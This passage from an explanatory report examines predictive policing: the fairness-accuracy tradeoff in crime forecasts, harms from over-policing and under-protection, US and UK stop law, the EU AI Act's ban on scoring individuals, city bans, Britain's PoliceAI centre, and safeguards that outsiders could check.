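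The researchers trained both versions on 2012 crime records from Indianapolis and tested them on 2013, using assault, robbery, burglary and car theft. With the ordinary model, Hispanic residents would have received two to four times as much patrol per person as white residents, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. The fair model would have made patrols nearly equal for robbery and car theft, but for assault and burglary, Black and Hispanic residents would still have received 20 to 35% more than white residents.

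The ordinary model's PAI was 30% to 250% higher than the fair model's, so the penalty reduced accuracy by about 25% to 70%, depending on the crime. The fair model still had a PAI of 6 to more than 15, far better than random patrol.

Wheeler (2018), in *New preprint*, found a similar tradeoff with a different method. In a hypothetical city, when patrols were made equal per resident, they covered areas with 17 crimes instead of 30. Wheeler suggests that police departments pursue a more modest goal of making sure a forecast doesn't worsen the existing racial disparity.

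Fairer predictive policing is not always less accurate. In the Baltimore simulation, *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, racial fairness was not correlated with accuracy, and fairness between neighbourhoods was correlated with higher accuracy. In Indianapolis, requiring equal patrols where recorded crime is unequal reduces accuracy.

Whether the penalty makes policing fairer depends on why recorded crime is higher in minority areas. Mohler and colleagues point out that it can correct the forecast if the cause is biased arrests, but that it takes protection away from victims if more people there really are being robbed. Victims often report each of the four crimes in the Indianapolis test themselves, so the second possibility is a serious concern.

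PredPol did not adopt the penalty. MacDonald told The Markup that it would "reduce the protection provided to vulnerable neighborhoods with the highest victimization rates". The company also did not give the study to its police customers, saying it was independent academic work, although two of the study's authors sat on PredPol's board.

### Over-policing and under-protection

Critics of forecasting worry most that extra patrols will harm people who have done nothing wrong. The Markup cites a study of New York which found that intensive policing of hot spots lowered the school performance of Black boys who lived there. Another study found that boys whom police stopped more often were more likely to report delinquent behaviour up to 18 months later. In cities with "crime-free housing" rules, such as Elgin, Illinois, a tenant's or guest's contact with police, even if minor, can lead to eviction.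 People in Essex told Amnesty they would avoid areas where they knew police were using forecasts.

Forecasts about people can lead to more direct intrusion. In Pasco County, Florida, sheriff's deputies made more than 12,500 checks on people from the department's list of predicted offenders. At least one in ten people on the list were minors, and many of those minors had only one or two previous arrests.

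People in poor and minority neighbourhoods are also often victims of crime, and many complain that police come too slowly or not at all. Mohler and colleagues describe areas where officers rush from one emergency call to the next and have no time for preventive patrols. Residents may then decide that the police are useless and stop reporting crime. If Jabri's estimate is right, withdrawing patrols from flagged boxes would lead to more robberies, assaults and burglaries there, and most of the harm would fall on people who live nearby.

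Both concerns can be justified in the same street, and much depends on what officers do there. In the example, moving from equal patrols to patrols in proportion to crime gives area A ten extra hours a day and prevents 30 more robberies there a year. If officers search one person every two hours in that extra time, they make 1,825 extra searches a year. At the British rate, about 1,260 of them would lead to no further action, or 42 for each robbery prevented. If officers search only one person a week, about one search would lead to no further action for each robbery prevented.

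Patrols don't have to lead to many arrests, as the Pittsburgh trial showed. A department could therefore send more patrols to dangerous places and limit searches there. This would reduce the conflict between the two concerns, though some residents may object to frequent patrols even without searches.

### Would people allocate patrols more fairly?

A police department that stops using forecasts still has to decide where to send its officers. Commanders and analysts usually work from the same crime records, along with their own experience, which may carry the same biases.

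Some evidence suggests that PredPol's predictions mostly matched existing policing patterns. In all 11 departments that gave The Markup detailed arrest data, the most-targeted areas already had more arrests per resident than the jurisdiction as a whole. Of the 29 departments with usable national statistics, 26 arrested Black people at a higher rate than white people. Police in West Springfield, Massachusetts, said they didn't renew their contract because they saw no need to pay for a system "to tell us what we already knew".

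In Elgin, the neighbourhoods with the most predictions had more than double the city's average percentage of Latino residents. The deputy police chief, Adam Schuessler, called this "policing bias-by-proxy" in Gizmodo's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases*. Elgin had stopped using the software by then, but stopping would not make its patrols fairer if officers kept going to the same places from memory.

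Outsiders can check software. Reporters could count PredPol's predictions by neighbourhood because the company had stored every one, whereas officers seldom record why they chose a street. Developers can also build a limit on disparity into software, as Mohler and colleagues did. But a flawed algorithm can repeat the same error on every shift in dozens of cities. Officers may also be more suspicious of someone they meet in an area that software has marked as dangerous.

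The Los Angeles trial can't show whether forecasts are fairer than officers' own judgement, because officers received a map on both kinds of day. To compare the two, researchers would need a third group of days on which officers chose where to patrol, and records of whom they stopped as well as whom they arrested.

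## What decisions may rest on recorded crime counts?

Whether a forecast is good enough to use depends on what happens when it is wrong. A council wastes some money if it improves the lighting on a street with no robbery problem, but an officer who searches people because of the street they are on will mostly search people who have done nothing.

### What an error costs

| Decision | What the forecast has to get right | Cost of a wrong flag |
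|---|---|---|
| Planning budgets and staffing for several years | Which districts have lasting problems | Money goes to the wrong district until the next review |
| Street lighting and social services | Which streets have lasting problems | A safer street gets help that another needed more |
| Patrol routes | Which cells are risky this week or month | Officers lose time, and residents see more police |
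| Stops and searches | What one person is doing now | Police detain an innocent person |
| Listing individuals | What one person will do over months or years | Someone may face repeated visits and stops |

Recorded crime is most useful for the decisions at the top of the table. A district with 400 burglaries a year has a chance error of about 5%, compared with 50% for a cell with four. Planners also don't need to know which day a crime will happen. In the example city, one in ten of the riskiest cells flagged for a year has a killing in that year, which is useless for timing a patrol but good enough for choosing where to put street lights.

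A larger count doesn't correct for unreported crime, however. A council that divides youth workers by recorded crime will send too few to districts where victims seldom call the police. Planners can reduce this error by also using other records. A hospital, for example, has a record of a stab wound even if the patient won't talk to the police. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* cites earlier work that combined police, hospital and ambulance data to find lasting hot spots of violence.

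When a prediction wrongly flags an area for patrol, the harm depends mostly on what officers do there. They do little harm if they walk down the street and talk to people, but much more if they search them.

### Can a forecast for a place justify a stop?

A forecast for a place gives almost no information about any one person there. In Plainfield, about one in 179 of Geolitica's predictions of a robbery or assault was correct. Suppose 200 people pass through a flagged area during the shift and, if a crime happens, one of them is the offender. The chance that a given passer-by is the offender is about one in 36,000, and it would be only one in 200 even if every prediction were correct.

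Since *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), police in the United States have needed reasonable suspicion, based on specific facts, that a person is involved in crime before stopping them. In *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000), the Supreme Court held that being in a high-crime area is not enough by itself to justify a stop, but that officers may consider the area along with other facts, such as the person running away at the sight of police.

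A forecast could therefore decide whether a stop is lawful in a borderline case. Police might lawfully stop a man who runs from them in a flagged box, while the same behaviour a few streets away would not justify a stop. One argument for allowing this is that a court could check a forecast's record, whereas the label "high-crime area" often rests on an officer's word. But the court would need the forecast's precision for that offence and time of day, which departments seldom publish.

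A court may require much more than a forecast to justify a search. In *United States v. Curry* (2020), officers patrolling a part of Richmond, Virginia, with several recent shootings heard gunfire, arrived within a minute and stopped men who were walking nearby. A federal appeals court ruled the search of one of them unlawful because the officers had no reason to suspect him in particular. A dissenting judge thought the ruling would seriously damage predictive policing.

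In England and Wales, police normally need reasonable grounds to suspect a person before searching them. The main exception is section 60 of the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994. If a senior officer reasonably believes that serious violence may happen in an area, police can search people there for weapons without suspecting them individually, for up to 24 hours at first. A crime forecast could contribute to that belief, so section 60 is the power through which forecasts could most directly lead to searches of people who have given no cause for suspicion.

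The 41 areas of London with six or more stabbings in a year averaged 7.6 each. If that rate continued, a 24-hour order made in one of them on past counts alone would coincide with a stabbing about one time in 48. The true figure is probably lower, because some of those areas had a high count by chance. An officer would need fresh information, such as a threat of revenge after an attack, to have good grounds for choosing a particular day.

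### The European ban on scoring people

The EU's AI Act restricts forecasts about people much more than forecasts about places. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) has banned AI systems that predict how likely someone is to commit a crime if the prediction is based "solely" on profiling that person or judging their personality and characteristics. The ban covers both selling and using such a system, and it can apply to a company that makes predictions for the police.

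Profiling means using automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, a definition the Act takes from EU data protection law. Almost any score that software calculates from a person's police file fits this definition, so what the ban covers depends on the word "solely".

The AI Act bans predicting a person's risk of offending "solely" from profiling or personality traits, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* give examples of what this covers. A system that predicts terrorism from age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status would be illegal. A system that scores children's risk of offending by the risk scores of their relatives and friends would probably be illegal too. A developer can't avoid the ban by adding a token fact about the person, because any other element has to be "real, substantial and meaningful".

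The Act also makes an explicit exception for AI that supports a human assessment of whether someone is involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. In one of the Commission's examples, police suspect two people of planning an armed robbery because they took part in online chats about buying guns. Police may then use software that combines crime forecasts for places with number-plate records of the suspects' cars.

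It is less clear how the ban applies to people who have a police record but are not suspects in any current case. The Commission would allow software to support decisions on releasing prisoners, because the human assessment in those decisions rests on past offences and behaviour in prison. By that reasoning, the British justice ministry's model of people on probation would probably be legal in the EU. The tool proposed in the West Midlands would be more likely to break the ban, because it would have scored everyone known to the police, including people with no history of serious violence. The Commission leaves such cases to be assessed individually.

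The ban covers only the risk of committing an offence, so it does not apply to predictions of who will become a victim. In its examples for law enforcement, the European Commission puts software that scores a person's risk of domestic violence in the Act's "high-risk" category. These systems are legal but will have to meet requirements, including on data quality and human oversight. A model like the one that predicted shooting victims in Chicago would probably be in the same category.

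The ban also does not cover place-based prediction. The European Commission's example is software that scores areas of a city for burglary or knife crime so that police can decide where to patrol. The system becomes person-based if it uses an area's score to assess someone who lives there. Software that raised a man's risk score because his street was a hot spot would be illegal if it relied only on such profiling.

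*Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum think tank, concludes that systems which escape the ban will still count as high-risk. This is generally true of police tools that score people, but not of maps. The European Commission places forecasts of when and where crime is likely outside the high-risk category as well as the ban, provided they aren't linked to identifiable people. PredPol's boxes would therefore have faced neither the ban nor the high-risk requirements, although EU data protection and discrimination law could still apply.

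These interpretations could change. The Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* only in May 2026. Its finished guidelines on the bans are not binding, because the EU's Court of Justice ultimately decides what the AI Act means. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for national security, and the Future of Privacy Forum points out that the guidelines don't explain how to distinguish national security from ordinary policing.

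An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 left the ban on crime prediction unchanged. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendment, it added bans on sexual images made without consent and on child sexual abuse material. More importantly for police, it also delayed the requirements for high-risk systems, including those used in law enforcement, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Until then, a tool that scores people but falls outside the ban doesn't have to meet those requirements.

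The amendment also gives developers a broader legal basis for using sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias. This could help with testing, because developers need to know people's ethnicity to measure whether a model makes more errors for one ethnic group.

Authorities have been able to enforce the bans since August 2025, but about a year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum found that nobody had announced any action under them.

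### Bans and withdrawals in American cities

Santa Cruz was one of PredPol's first customers, and in 2020 it became the first American city to ban predictive policing. The ordinance lets the council approve a system later only if peer-reviewed research shows that it protects civil rights and won't perpetuate bias.

Los Angeles had dropped PredPol two months earlier, but its police chief, Michel Moore, attributed the decision to budget pressure from the pandemic. The withdrawal is therefore weak evidence that the city had found the software ineffective or unfair.

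New Orleans and Oakland passed bans within a year of Santa Cruz's. Oakland's ban covers forecasts of both places and people but exempts software that only maps past crime. A ban like this removes the vendor and its claims of precision, but police can still use a hot-spot map, which may send them to much the same streets because PredPol's boxes seldom moved far from the old hot spots.

Pittsburgh also suspended its hot-spot programme over concerns about racial bias, although the programme's trial provides the strongest evidence that patrols in predicted places can reduce violence.

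No federal law appears to ban or license crime forecasting by local police, and no state appears to have a general ban. An April 2025 White House memo required federal agencies to test their own "high-impact" AI before using it and to stop using any that didn't meet minimum standards, but it doesn't bind city police. They must still follow civil rights law and the constitutional limits on stops.

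### Britain's new centre and the planned crime map

Britain has no equivalent of the EU ban. Chief officers decide whether their forces use AI, within general laws on equality and data protection.

In June 2026 the government launched PoliceAI, a national centre for AI in policing in England and Wales, with £75 million over three years. The centre will test products for accuracy and bias, and it promised a first version of a public register of police AI tools by the autumn, according to the UK government's *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*. The centre can advise a force against a poor product, but the UK government's *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) states that chief officers, not the centre, will make the ethical judgements about whether to use a tool.

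PoliceAI's priorities for its first year include organising case files, analysing CCTV and checking the quality of crime data, but not crime forecasting. Checking the data could make forecasts more accurate, even if the centre does no forecasting work itself.

The government plans to forecast crime through a separate project, an interactive map of England and Wales that would show where crime is likely to happen. In August 2025 it announced £4 million for prototypes, and it aims to have the map working by 2030. The announcement mentioned data from police, councils and social services, including the behaviour of known offenders. The map would be place-based if it used such data only to score streets, but it would also be a list of individuals if officers could click on a street and see the people whose data contributed to its score.

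Amnesty wants Britain to ban both kinds of prediction. In 2025 the Green MP Siân Berry proposed a ban as an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill, but it failed. Ministers are moving in the other direction. In their January 2026 white paper on police reform, they complained that the police were "radically under-utilising technology and data", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Home Office announces sweeping police technology plans*.

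The new register could at least show which police forces make forecasts. The government already has a standard format in which public bodies can describe their algorithms, but police don't have to use it. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* reports that only two police entries had appeared by 2025. The government says it expects every chief constable to complete the new register and "will act where this is not the case". But it also expects the disclosure rules to follow the exemptions in freedom of information law, which could keep some details secret.

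### What a British workshop accepted

The same study, published in August 2026, describes a one-day workshop where 15 police officers and staff, 11 community representatives and four academics discussed 13 uses of AI in policing, with a focus on racial bias. Small mixed groups rated each use as low risk, medium risk (acceptable only in specific contexts and with rigorous checks) or unacceptable.

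All three groups that rated hot-spot mapping chose medium risk. They thought it was legitimate to plan where officers go, but objected to using arrest data as the main input and to treating more arrests as the goal. Participants worried that patrols would follow crime from place to place without addressing its causes. They were more hopeful about sharing the maps with other agencies and using them for long-term policy, two uses in which errors do the least harm.

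All four groups that rated tools for predicting a person's risk of reoffending called them unacceptable. They objected to the idea itself as well as to how police carry it out. Some suggested asking what would help a person not to reoffend, such as housing or a job. Two groups rated predicting victims unacceptable, and three rated it medium risk.

The workshop can't show what the public thinks, because the organisers recruited mainly through networks connected to the police's own race action plan. People who reject any cooperation with the police were missing, and they might have rejected the maps as well. The researchers also warn against applying the ratings in other countries, since a mistaken stop is less likely to turn deadly in Britain, where most officers don't carry guns. They say that citing their work as support for adopting a technology would be a misuse of it.

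### Safeguards that outsiders could check

Advice to use a system "responsibly" is hard to enforce, but a city could write specific conditions into the contract or policy for a forecasting tool.

An oversight body could require the force to publish its precision for each offence in terms that officers and residents can understand, as the number of predictions made and the number that were right. In Plainfield, the software made about 19 predictions of a robbery or assault a day, and one was right about every nine days. For burglary it made 34 a day, and one was right about every five weeks. A combined figure for all crimes would hide this difference. Patrols can prevent a predicted crime and so make a correct prediction look wrong, so the force should measure precision in flagged cells that get no extra patrols.

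The force should publish the same figures for a simple count of past crimes in the same area. If the software does no better than the count, the force has no reason to pay for it. This comparison needs only data the force already has.

Leaving out incidents that officers discover themselves would weaken feedback loops and address part of the workshop's objection to arrest data. The force would lose most of its ability to forecast drug possession, but those forecasts mainly show where officers have searched before. The data would still miss crimes that victims don't report to the police, so the force would still need to compare its maps with surveys or hospital records.

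Patrol logs are necessary for almost any later evaluation. They should record how long officers spent in each cell, whom they stopped and what they found. Automatic tracking isn't enough. In Los Angeles, parked cars accounted for much of the recorded patrol time. Detailed logs would also allow the city to end a programme that prevented few crimes but led to many fruitless searches.

Before deployment, a force can run the software for several months without showing the forecasts to officers, as Kent did. PoliceAI plans a testing environment where forces can try models on data before using them. The Dutch probation service was already using OxRec, a tool for predicting reoffending, about 44,000 times a year when an investigation found serious faults in it. The tool relied on outdated data and had misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The justice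 ministry told the service to fix the tool or stop using it.

A city should also decide in advance what result would end the programme, because after a few years people can find an excuse for almost any outcome. Testing whether the forecasts are accurate takes far less data than testing whether they reduce crime, since any reduction may be too small to detect. Suppose 1,000 burglaries occur during a trial run without patrols. The software's cells contain 250 of them and the cells chosen by a simple count contain 200, with 150 in both. That leaves 100 burglaries only in the software's cells and 50 only in the count's, a split that would almost never happen by chance if the two methods were equally good.

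With 100 burglaries and the same proportions, the split would be 10 to 5. Chance alone would produce a result at least that favourable to the software about 15% of the time. A large city could therefore apply such a rule to burglary within a few months, while a small town might need years. Even a large city might never collect enough homicides, so it should not buy software on the promise of predicting them.
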